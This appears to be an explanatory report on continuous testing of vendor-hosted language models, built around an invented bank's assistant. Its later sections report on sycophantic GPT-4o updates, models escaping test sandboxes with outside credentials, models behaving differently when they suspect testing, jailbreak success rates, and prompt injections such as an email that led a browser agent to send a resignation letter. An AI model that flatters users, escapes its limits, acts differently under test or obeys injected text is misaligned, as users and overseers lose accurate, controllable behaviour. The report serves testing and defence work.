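# Continuous testing of vendor-supplied language models in enterprise deployments

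## The system being tested and who controls each part

Continuous testing of vendor-supplied language models means repeatedly checking, after approval, that a product built on another company's model still behaves as the product's owner needs. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely continuations of the text it receives. Firms now build these models into customer service, document review and decision support, but few of them train the model themselves. The *vendor* trains the model and decides when to release, change or retire it. The *host* runs the servers, and may be the vendor, a cloud platform or the firm itself. The *deploying firm* builds the model into its own product. Testing is awkward because the deploying firm is responsible for the result, while other companies control much of what shapes the model's responses.

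A firm that buys access to a model gets a *served model*, which is everything that produces a response behind a model name: weights, serving software, default settings, filters and routing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveys what nine vendors and seven hosts disclose about changes after release. It points out that current rules mostly apply to the weights, whereas many changes happen in the other parts.

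This report uses an invented bank as its example throughout. The bank's assistant answers questions about customers' accounts, retrieves policy documents and can raise refund requests. It handles 10,000 conversations a day. The bank cares about three failures: wrong answers, disclosure of another customer's data, and unauthorised refunds.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks why the bank charged her £12 last week and whether she can have the money back. Her message reaches the bank's app, which checks who she is and assembles a request to the model. The request contains her message, the name of a model, some settings, and a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the bank sends with every conversation. The bank writes all of this except her message, and it can see every change if it keeps records. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing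 guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, treats prompts as specifications of behaviour and recommends that firms put them under version control and retest them whenever the model changes.

The vendor's defaults apply to any setting the bank leaves blank, and these defaults can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 29 May 2026 the default cache for processed prompts went from in-memory to 24 hours for organisations without a zero-retention arrangement. That change concerned data handling more than the model's answers. But the amount of reasoning a model does before it replies also has a default, and a firm that wants to control it has to set it in the request.

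Before sending the request, the app searches the bank's policy documents for passages about fees and adds them to it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The bank owns the documents, but the people who edit them may work in a legal or product team and may not know that a language model reads them. A revised fee schedule then changes the assistant's answers even though no one has changed the assistant. Search and generation can also fail separately, as Badagi and colleagues stress. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the search worked. When the search returns the wrong passages, the model writes a fluent answer from the wrong evidence. The model may also ignore the right passages or add to them.

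The bank may not control every part of retrieval. The search usually relies on an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning. Google publishes retirement dates for its embedding models, as it does for its language models, so a firm that relies on one must eventually replace it and recheck its search results.

The request then goes through safety filters, which are separate classifiers or rules that block or alter the model's inputs and outputs. The bank, the vendor and the host may each run their own. The bank's filter, for example, might scan outgoing text for account numbers. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies default content filtering that OpenAI's own API (the interface through which software sends requests) does not, so the same underlying model can behave differently on each. Whoever runs a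 filter can change it, and the bank mostly sees the effects. Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered moderation scores for inputs and outputs, and a dashboard of blocked requests. A rise in blocked requests could come from customers or from a retrained filter, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Routing decides which model, on which machine, takes the request. Sometimes the firm chooses to use a router, such as Microsoft's, which selects among GPT-5 family models by cost and quality. In other cases, routing is internal to the vendor or host, which can change it at will. Abraham and Bucknall did not find API responses that disclose the route for any of the nine vendors. The response does include a model name, but the vendor supplies it and the customer cannot independently check it.

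The route ends at the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. On a hosted service, the bank can neither change nor inspect them. The vendor can change them, and a host can change how it stores them. Many hosts reduce the numerical precision of weights to save memory (quantization), but Abraham and Bucknall found that only one host of seven, Together AI, disclosed the precision it used for each model. They also found that Replicate identifies every deployment by a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the deployed material, so an evaluator who noted the hash can later confirm that the host still serves the identical version. No other vendor or host in the survey offered an equivalent, which suggests that the others are unwilling to provide one more than they are technically unable to.

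The host controls the serving software, which loads the weights onto chips, groups requests and picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI announced that an optimised serving stack had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the weights unchanged. On 13 March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 took in images. Both models kept their names. A bank whose customers send photographs of receipts would have had good reason to rerun its tests after the March fix, which OpenAI reported in a changelog entry.

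The last part of the system is its tools, which the model needs because it cannot read a database or move money by itself. The model writes a structured request, for instance to fetch a customer's recent transactions, and other software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model writes its answer. The bank writes its own account and refund tools, decides what they permit and can log every call. The design of these tools determines much of what testing must later find. If the account tool accepts any account number the model supplies, a wrong number can expose another customer's data. The bank can remove that risk by having the tool take the customer's identity from the login session, so that the model cannot fetch another customer's record through it, whatever the conversation contains. Similarly, a refund tool that enforces its limits in ordinary code prevents the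 model from exceeding them.

Vendors also run some of the tools that their models use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists web search, file search, a code interpreter and a hosted command line among the model's tools. OpenAI runs these tools and can change them. In June 2026, for example, web search began to return images as well as text. A firm that uses hosted file search for its policy documents also gives the vendor control over part of its retrieval step.

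### Snapshots and aliases

The firm asks for a model by name, which may be a snapshot or an alias. A *snapshot* is meant to denote one fixed version, while an *alias* is a name that the vendor redirects to newer versions over time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists both the alias `gpt-5.5` and the dated snapshot `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. Vendors redirect some aliases often. `chat-latest`, which follows the model in OpenAI's ChatGPT product, has four entries in the company's changelog between 5 May and 6 August 2026, and in each OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese vendor DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

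Whether a model name includes a date does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names with that generation. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that undated names like `claude-sonnet-4-6` are aliases. Abraham and Bucknall cite that name as an alias in one passage but credit Anthropic with fixed identifiers in another. In Google's table of automatically updated aliases, `gemini-2.0-flash` points to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, but `gemini-2.5-pro` points to `gemini-2.5-pro`. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives only the undated `gpt-6-astra` and labels it the default snapshot.

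So the firm has to look the name up, and the vendor may document little about it. All nine vendors in the *Silent Updates* survey expose dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin, and two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

Vendors also promise different things for a snapshot. OpenAI says snapshots lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. Anthropic says only that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. It says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of an unexpected shift under an unchanged name. Anthropic's narrower claim is safer to plan around. OpenAI's image fix, made under an unchanged model name,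 also supports this.

Snapshots are also temporary. OpenAI moves each model through three states: active, deprecated (the company has announced a shutdown date, but the model still works) and shut down. Cloud platforms add another layer of naming. On Azure, the firm sends requests to a *deployment*, an entry in its own account that points to a particular model version. Microsoft offers three upgrade policies for standard deployments: switch when a new default version appears, switch when the current version expires, or never switch automatically and stop working on the retirement date. A firm that chooses a specific snapshot but leaves the deployment on automatic upgrade can therefore still be moved to a different version. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before an Azure OpenAI model gets a new default version, and the firm can check which version a deployment uses at any time.

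### Four hosting arrangements

Where the model runs determines how much of the path above the firm can inspect or hold still.

| Arrangement | Who runs the servers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own API | The vendor | OpenAI API, Claude API |
| Cloud platform's managed endpoint | The cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock, standard deployments on Azure |
| Capacity reserved for one customer | The vendor or the cloud platform | Provisioned deployments on Azure |
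| Weights run by the firm | The deploying firm, on machines it owns or rents | OpenAI's open-weight models |

A managed endpoint can sharply separate the host from the vendor. When a vendor supplies a model to Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies the vendor's software into accounts that AWS operates and the vendor cannot enter. Reserved capacity may follow different rules from the standard service. On Azure, automatic version updates apply only to standard deployments, and customers manage updates for provisioned ones separately. Customers can run the weights themselves only if the vendor releases them. OpenAI's *All models* lists a group of open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, separately from its flagship models.

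Firms using the same cloud can have different arrangements. AWS's *Available models* describes a service called Claude Platform on AWS, which uses Anthropic's own model names, while Bedrock adds a prefix to them. "We use Claude on AWS" is therefore too vague to identify the system being tested. A usable test record includes the service, the region, the exact model name in the request, and the deployment's version where there is one.

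### Four kinds of testing

People use "testing" and "evaluation" loosely for at least four activities, and they can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

Capability evaluation measures whether the system can do a kind of work well enough. The familiar form is the public benchmark, a standard set of problems on which vendors compare models. The bank needs its own version, which uses real types of account questions and has answers checked by its staff. Badagi and colleagues write that benchmarks help a firm choose a model, but only evaluation on its own domain shows whether the product is ready. Their example is a model that leads on coding benchmarks but keeps breaking a financial firm's internal formatting rules.

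Regression testing checks whether anything has got worse. The tester reruns a fixed set of inputs after a change or a period of time and compares the results with earlier ones. The difference between runs matters more than the absolute score. A revised system prompt might improve nine answers in ten and make the tenth worse, which the bank would miss if it compared only the averages and not each case. If the assistant uses tools, the comparison should cover its tool calls as well as its final text, because an agent (a model that acts through tools) can reach the right answer through wrong steps. For example, the assistant might correctly tell the customer that her refund is on its way, but a test of that text alone would not show that it requested the refund before checking that she was entitled to one.

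Red teaming tests whether an attacker can make the system fail. People or programs attack it and change their approach as they learn. Against the bank, they might pose as another customer, or hide instructions in a document that the assistant will read and may wrongly follow, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Red teaming is most needed for disclosure and unauthorised refunds, because ordinary questions may never trigger them. Once the bank has fixed a vulnerability, it can add the successful attack to its regression set. The saved attack then tests whether that vulnerability has returned, but gives little information about undiscovered ones.

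Monitoring live traffic shows what is happening to real customers now, including in situations that no test author imagined. It also covers far more conversations than a test does. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would occur at the bank about once a day, whereas a test of 500 cases drawn from the same traffic would include it in roughly one run out of twenty. But live questions don't come with correct answers written in advance, so the fault can occur every day and go unnoticed unless a person or a program grades a sample of conversations.

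Hosts also monitor traffic for their own purposes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that breaks the terms of AWS or of the model's vendor. AWS's *Data retention* states that customers using a few models, including Claude Fable 5, must let AWS keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days for possible human review, and that AWS does not share them with the vendor. Reviewers looking for misuse have no reason to notice that the assistant quoted last year's overdraft fee, so the bank has to check for such errors itself.

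## Why one test before launch is not enough

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 500 cases in March, and the assistant answers 480 (96%) correctly. That result describes one combination of model, serving software, prompt, documents and tools, tested on one set of questions. If any part of the combination changes enough by September to alter the answers, the 96% in the bank's records is no longer good evidence of how well the assistant performs.

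A test result can go out of date for five reasons. The vendor or host may change how it serves the model while the name still refers to the same model (*version drift*). The vendor may replace or retire the model behind the name, or redirect the name to another model (*product drift*). The bank may change its own prompts, documents or tools. Customers may start to ask about different things. Attackers may find new methods.

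*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies failures, including those caused by silent vendor updates, shifts in user input and out-of-date retrieved documents. Bajaj, an independent researcher, argues that these failures can all look like the same wrong answer to a customer, but each needs a different repair. He also found that neither monitoring nor tests flagged the problem in 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents. That percentage is only a rough indication, because the collection is small and incidents that become public are not a random sample.

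### Changes in how the vendor serves the model

Claude Fable 5 is a clear example of version drift. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation that the Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and that Anthropic then redeployed the model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A test of the weights alone would have given the same result before and after, but a test of the bank's assistant might have given a different one, because a new filter can block a customer's description of card fraud that the old one let through.

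Version drift can also come from faults that the vendor doesn't know about. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. On 5 August the company's router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). About 0.8% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A misconfiguration deployed on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text from consideration.

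Results for the same model name differed between hosts. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect either platform. A customer who tested on Anthropic's API and deployed on Bedrock, or the reverse, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own service.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups all missed the bugs. The company says this was mainly because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the fault from a test that scores only the final result. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback.

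The bank would have had the same difficulty. At a rate of 0.8%, the routing fault would have affected about four of its 500 test cases, and not every misrouted request produces a wrong answer. In live use, the same rate would have affected about 80 of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations, assuming one request per conversation. Once a request reached a wrong server, later requests from the same user were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. A short test that reached only correct servers would not have detected the fault.

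Customers also could not have relied on prompt notice. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. The technical explanation followed on 17 September. Anthropic has since committed to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test before deployment cannot catch a fault that a later routing change introduces.

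### Changes to the model behind the name

On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to a newer model, `gemini-3.8-flash`. Facchini notes that Google announced this in a changelog, but that the model's responses did not indicate the change. Test results for the older model therefore no longer describe the model that answers requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`.

A vendor can also retrain a model and keep its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company did this with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The retrained model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week,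 ChatGPT users who chose GPT-4o had received the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no general problem, and users in a small live comparison liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it chose to trust the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. Its early explanation is that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together caused the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

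OpenAI had expected a subtle change, so it didn't proactively announce the update. A firm that uses an alias which follows ChatGPT, such as `chat-latest`, is exposed to such updates. In the bank's case, a sycophantic model might agree with a customer that she deserves a refund when the policy gives her none. A regression set of neutral questions about fees could miss this because it includes no customer pushing for a particular answer.

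*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences. GPT-4's accuracy in deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The study did not follow one fixed version over time, though many readers took these figures as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

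In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this reading. They distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the further training that regularly follows a model's main training, can change its behaviour a great deal while leaving its abilities largely the same. They argue that the study found changes in behaviour and no evidence of lost ability. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-primes, none with a small factor, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime". Neither could reliably do the task. The revised study includes non-primes and still reports the fall from 84% to 51%, but it drew them at random, and most such numbers have a small factor such as 2 or 5. The apparent size of the decline therefore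 depends heavily on which numbers the tester chooses.

The programming result arose because the June model had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when another program used it directly. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs was 52% for the March model and 70% for the June model.

The objection corrects the claim about ability, but a change in format can still break a firm's software. If the bank's refund tool accepts only a bare number and the new model writes the number inside a sentence, refunds fail even though the new model reasons better. Average accuracy can also hide changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

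### The firm's own changes

The deploying firm usually changes its system more often than the vendor changes the model. Even a new line in the system prompt can justify retesting, as Anthropic found in spring 2026 with Claude Code, a programming assistant it builds on its own model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product and finds that the underlying API was unaffected.

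The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem to freeze. Users noticed the drop in quality, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour resume faster by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, this made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

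Each change had passed Anthropic's checks. The prompt instruction went through several weeks of internal testing without any apparent regression. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. The idle-session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. One reason, according to InfoQ (2026), is that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public. The bank can make the same mistake if it tests in a separate environment with last month's documents or a different refund limit.

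InfoQ also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had become more likely to edit before investigating a problem. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. A firm that deploys a model and keeps comparable logs can look for such shifts in its own product without waiting for the vendor.

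### New questions and new attacks

A test result can become outdated even if neither the vendor nor the firm changes anything, because users may start asking for different things. A test set reflects what users asked, or what its author expected them to ask, when the firm put it together. In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of OpenAI's work, and it made the lack of a sycophancy test matter more.

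For the bank, the shift could follow a new product or a news story. Suppose 2% of customers asked about mortgage difficulties in March and 15% do in September. If the assistant answers 80% of these questions correctly and 97% of all others, its overall accuracy falls from 96.7% to 94.5%, although its answer to any given question is no worse than before. Rerunning the March test would show no change, so the bank has to compare the test set with recent conversations to detect the shift.

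Attackers add a further difficulty because they look for whatever the tests omitted. Chen and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer, and it answered 21% of them directly. They then put each question inside a popular jailbreak from a public website, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, and the same version answered 78%. A firm that had tested only the plain questions would have recorded 21%, though anyone who visited the website could have obtained 78%. The June version answered 5% of the plain questions and 31% of those inside the jailbreak, so the newer model had reduced the problem but not removed it.

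The experiment shows how far a result can depend on which attacks the tester knows, although it does not show an attack appearing after a launch. A low attack success rate from March is therefore weak evidence of how well the assistant would resist a method published in June. To keep the result current, the bank has to add new attacks and let testers adapt them to its assistant, which takes more work than rerunning the old set.

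### A test repeated after a year

Outside researchers often cannot tell whether a vendor has replaced a model or changed how it is served. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared their results with those the benchmark's creators got in mid-August. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed, while results for GPT-4o stayed about the same. However, different teams ran the two tests, and the vendor can switch the model name they used to an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that this comparison and several other studies of drift do not state the smallest change their measurements could detect.

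Facchini's study is more careful on both points. It examines whether the results of a model's fairness test still hold a year later. The model plays a venture capitalist, reads a short startup pitch, and decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. The names, with matching pronouns, signal gender and one of six origins. The university is either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. One run tests 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls.

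Facchini ran this test on four models in September 2025 and on six in September 2026. Facchini ran it again in October 2026 on six models, with five extra pitches, for a total of 248,400 calls. After a year, only one of the original four models, OpenAI's dated snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was still available under its old name. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the host Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used.

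GPT-4.1 gave more money to founders from elite universities on both dates, but the difference shrank. In September 2025, they received €16,950 more on average, and a year later they received €12,966 more. Facchini measures this difference with *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values spread. In September 2025, the standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. A year later, d was 0.37. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

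The study covers nine effects, including gender, origin and the country of the university. A joint test of all nine gave p = 0.005, meaning that if nothing had changed, differences at least this large would appear in about one comparison in 200. The individual effects are less certain. For example, the apparent premium for French names fell from d = 0.30 to zero, but the French group contains only six names, and the model may react to a particular name more than to a French origin. Facchini therefore repeated the tests, treating each of the 36 founder names as one observation and correcting for the higher chance of a false positive across nine tests. No individual effect remained statistically significant. The corrected p for the fall in the elite premium rose from 0.029 with calls as the observations to 0.585 with names.

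This does not show that the individual effects stayed the same. Facchini calculated that the analysis by name could reliably detect a change in the elite premium only if it was at least 0.18, and the observed fall was 0.10. The study gives reasonable evidence that the overall pattern changed but does not establish which effects changed.

Two further weaknesses limit the study as evidence about the cause. First, Facchini's software did not record which model the API reported serving in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the claim that GPT-4.1 produced the 2025 answers rests on the code that made the requests. The prompts were identical on both dates, so a change in wording cannot explain the result. But Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it was served, and calls version drift an interpretation. Second, Facchini finalized the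 hypothesis after the first two rounds of data, so the study is weaker confirmation than one that fixed its hypothesis first.

The October run helps show how much a model varies over a short time. After five weeks, three of the six models showed no change that survived correction. These were GPT-4.1, whose elite premium was almost unchanged at 0.38, and the newer models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Google's model had changed identity between the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but only the analysis of individual calls supports this, and the model had also varied considerably within its September run. Claude Fable 5.1 changed most clearly, from 0.71 to 0.88. This change survived the stricter analysis, and the model name in its responses stayed the same throughout. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so even this could be unusually large ordinary variation rather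 than a lasting change.

Facchini also compared the four original models with their successors. The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs, but only the OpenAI models were run on the same day. The other three successors were run a year after the originals, so the delay may explain part of those differences. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities slightly more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With the new model, the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A firm that reused a test of only the amounts given to funded founders would have seen an improvement, so firms should consider what an old test measures before reusing it on a new model.

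Cohen's d can also mislead because it depends on how spread out the amounts are. Between Mistral's two models it rose from 0.23 to 0.51, although the gap in euros shrank slightly, because the newer model's amounts were less spread out. For a business decision, the bank should also look at the original units, such as euros or the number of wrong refunds.

Part of the original result still held in later tests. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October, though its size varied widely. A property that models from different vendors share may persist when any one of them is replaced. Knowing that a problem probably persists would help the bank choose what to test next, but the bank could not infer from this whether a new model's error rate stays within an agreed limit.

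### How much warning vendors give

A firm cannot count on a vendor's announcement to leave it enough time to test again. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and terms of five vendors and Together AI at the end of October 2026, and found that stated notice periods for generally available models range from none to six months.

| Company | Stated notice before retirement | What happened to a model in the study |
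|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still active, with retirement no earlier than September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn in May 2026; only the removal date on record |

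In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice periods, OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice promised in their documentation. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for shortening it for GPT-4.1. Two cases are too few to estimate how often vendors fall short, but they are enough to show that a firm should not build its schedule on the full stated period.

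These periods also cover only the end of a model's availability. Vendors publish dates for retirements and redirections, but Facchini found little comparable information about changes to how models are served. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the same model's output. It does not say there whether it made such a change between the two tests of GPT-4.1.

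None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes, and all reserve the vendor's right to change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day commitment, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. The analysis is limited because it covers only public terms, while large customers may negotiate their own, and because a single coder classified the passages with help from a language model.

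### Whether a snapshot solves the problem

Using a snapshot and then leaving the system alone helps with only part of the problem.

| Reason a result expires | Effect of using a snapshot |
|---|---|
| The vendor redirects the name to another model | Prevents it, if the vendor keeps its promise |
| The vendor retires the model | Only delays it until the shutdown date |
| The vendor or host changes the serving | Does not prevent it |
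| The firm changes prompts, documents or tools | Does not prevent it |
| Users ask about different things | Does not prevent it |
| Attackers find new methods | Does not prevent it |

The evidence for the third row comes from cases in which the model's name did not change. Anthropic's routing bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 although the company had not released a new version. GPT-4.1 gave a different pattern of answers after a year, even though Facchini requested the same dated snapshot both times.

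A test before launch is no longer enough once the vendor retires the model. OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 snapshot in April 2025 and plans to shut it down in January 2027, 21 months later. A bank that launched on it in October 2025 would have had 15 months before it needed a replacement, with only three months' notice of the shutdown. It would then have to test the new model and might have to rewrite its prompts.

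The bank should still use a snapshot where the vendor offers one. A snapshot lets the bank choose when to move to a new model, within the period the vendor allows. It also makes test results easier to interpret. If the score drops while the bank is using an alias, the bank has to check first whether the vendor has switched models. With a snapshot, a switch is much less likely to be the cause, so the bank can start with its own recent changes and the vendor's notices about serving.

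A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can control when the model and its serving software change. Even then, customers can bring new questions, staff can edit the policy documents, and an attack published after launch can work against the unchanged weights.

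## What vendors test and what their results tell a customer

Vendors test their models before and after release and publish some of the results, which gives the bank some evidence before it runs its own tests. The main document is the *system card*, which a vendor issues with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. A system card may replace some of the bank's own testing, depending on what the vendor tested and how closely the tested system resembles the bank's assistant.

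### Red teaming before release

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. In most scenarios, the model could complete its task only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

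This matters to a firm that gives a model tools, because a model that looks for credentials may also use an account tool in ways nobody intended. But Anthropic built the scenarios to invite escapes, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would overstep in a bank. The comparison between versions is more informative. Anthropic released all three within about five months, and the results differed so much that a figure for one version is a poor guide to the next.

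Models may also behave differently when they treat a prompt as a possible test. Help Net Security reports that the output of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, referred to possibly being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from its own staff's use, research into the model's internal workings, and outside testers.

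The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers, according to VentureBeat. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside evaluators that tested Anthropic's model before its September 2026 release, Frontier Design and METR. The UK's AI Security Institute joined them in testing Mythos 5.2.

Outside testers have less reason than the vendor to overlook a problem, but they do not always test the version that customers receive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the released version. Outside testers also have their own priorities. Anthropic cites METR's work on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, to support its view that the model does not dangerously speed up AI research. That is an important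 question, but the answer doesn't help a bank judge whether its assistant will quote the right overdraft fee.

### Automated attackers

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that people are slow at finding prompt injections because they have to write one, submit it, read the response and revise. Google therefore uses programs to search for attacks. In its test, an attacker sends a user an email with hidden instructions meant to make Gemini send the user's secrets to the attacker's address. One search method rewrites the instructions to be more persuasive in each round. Another mainly looks for random-looking strings of text that happen to work.

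Google then tries the finished attacks on conversations that contain invented passport numbers and were not used in the search. This shows whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it. Google reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, for the best attack it found. This suits a customer better than an average, because a real attacker would use whichever method works best.

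A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model resists attacks well. Two of the search methods succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than against the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google thinks this is probably because the smaller model is less capable, rather than more resilient. A model that cannot follow the attacker's instructions properly will look safe in such a test. If the bank replaces a small model with a more capable one, it cannot assume that the rate will stay low.

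Whether the attacker can adapt also matters. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) evaluates defences against both non-adaptive attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence does, and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it. A good score against a fixed list of attacks may only show that the defence recognises those attacks, so customers should give more weight to adaptive tests.

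*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an adaptive attacker in detail. Atlas is a web browser in which a model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success over many attempts, to train a second language model to attack it. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

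In one attack this system found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI says the automated attacker can get the agent to carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

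This is good evidence that OpenAI looks hard for failures, but much weaker evidence of how safe Atlas is, because OpenAI reports no attack success rate from before or after the resulting security update.

### Rollout, bounties, monitoring and patches

Vendors can limit the damage from anything their tests missed by releasing a model in stages. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's June 2026 launch of one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and planned to widen access later. It released Fable 5 for general use, with safety filters it had deliberately made too cautious at first. These filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

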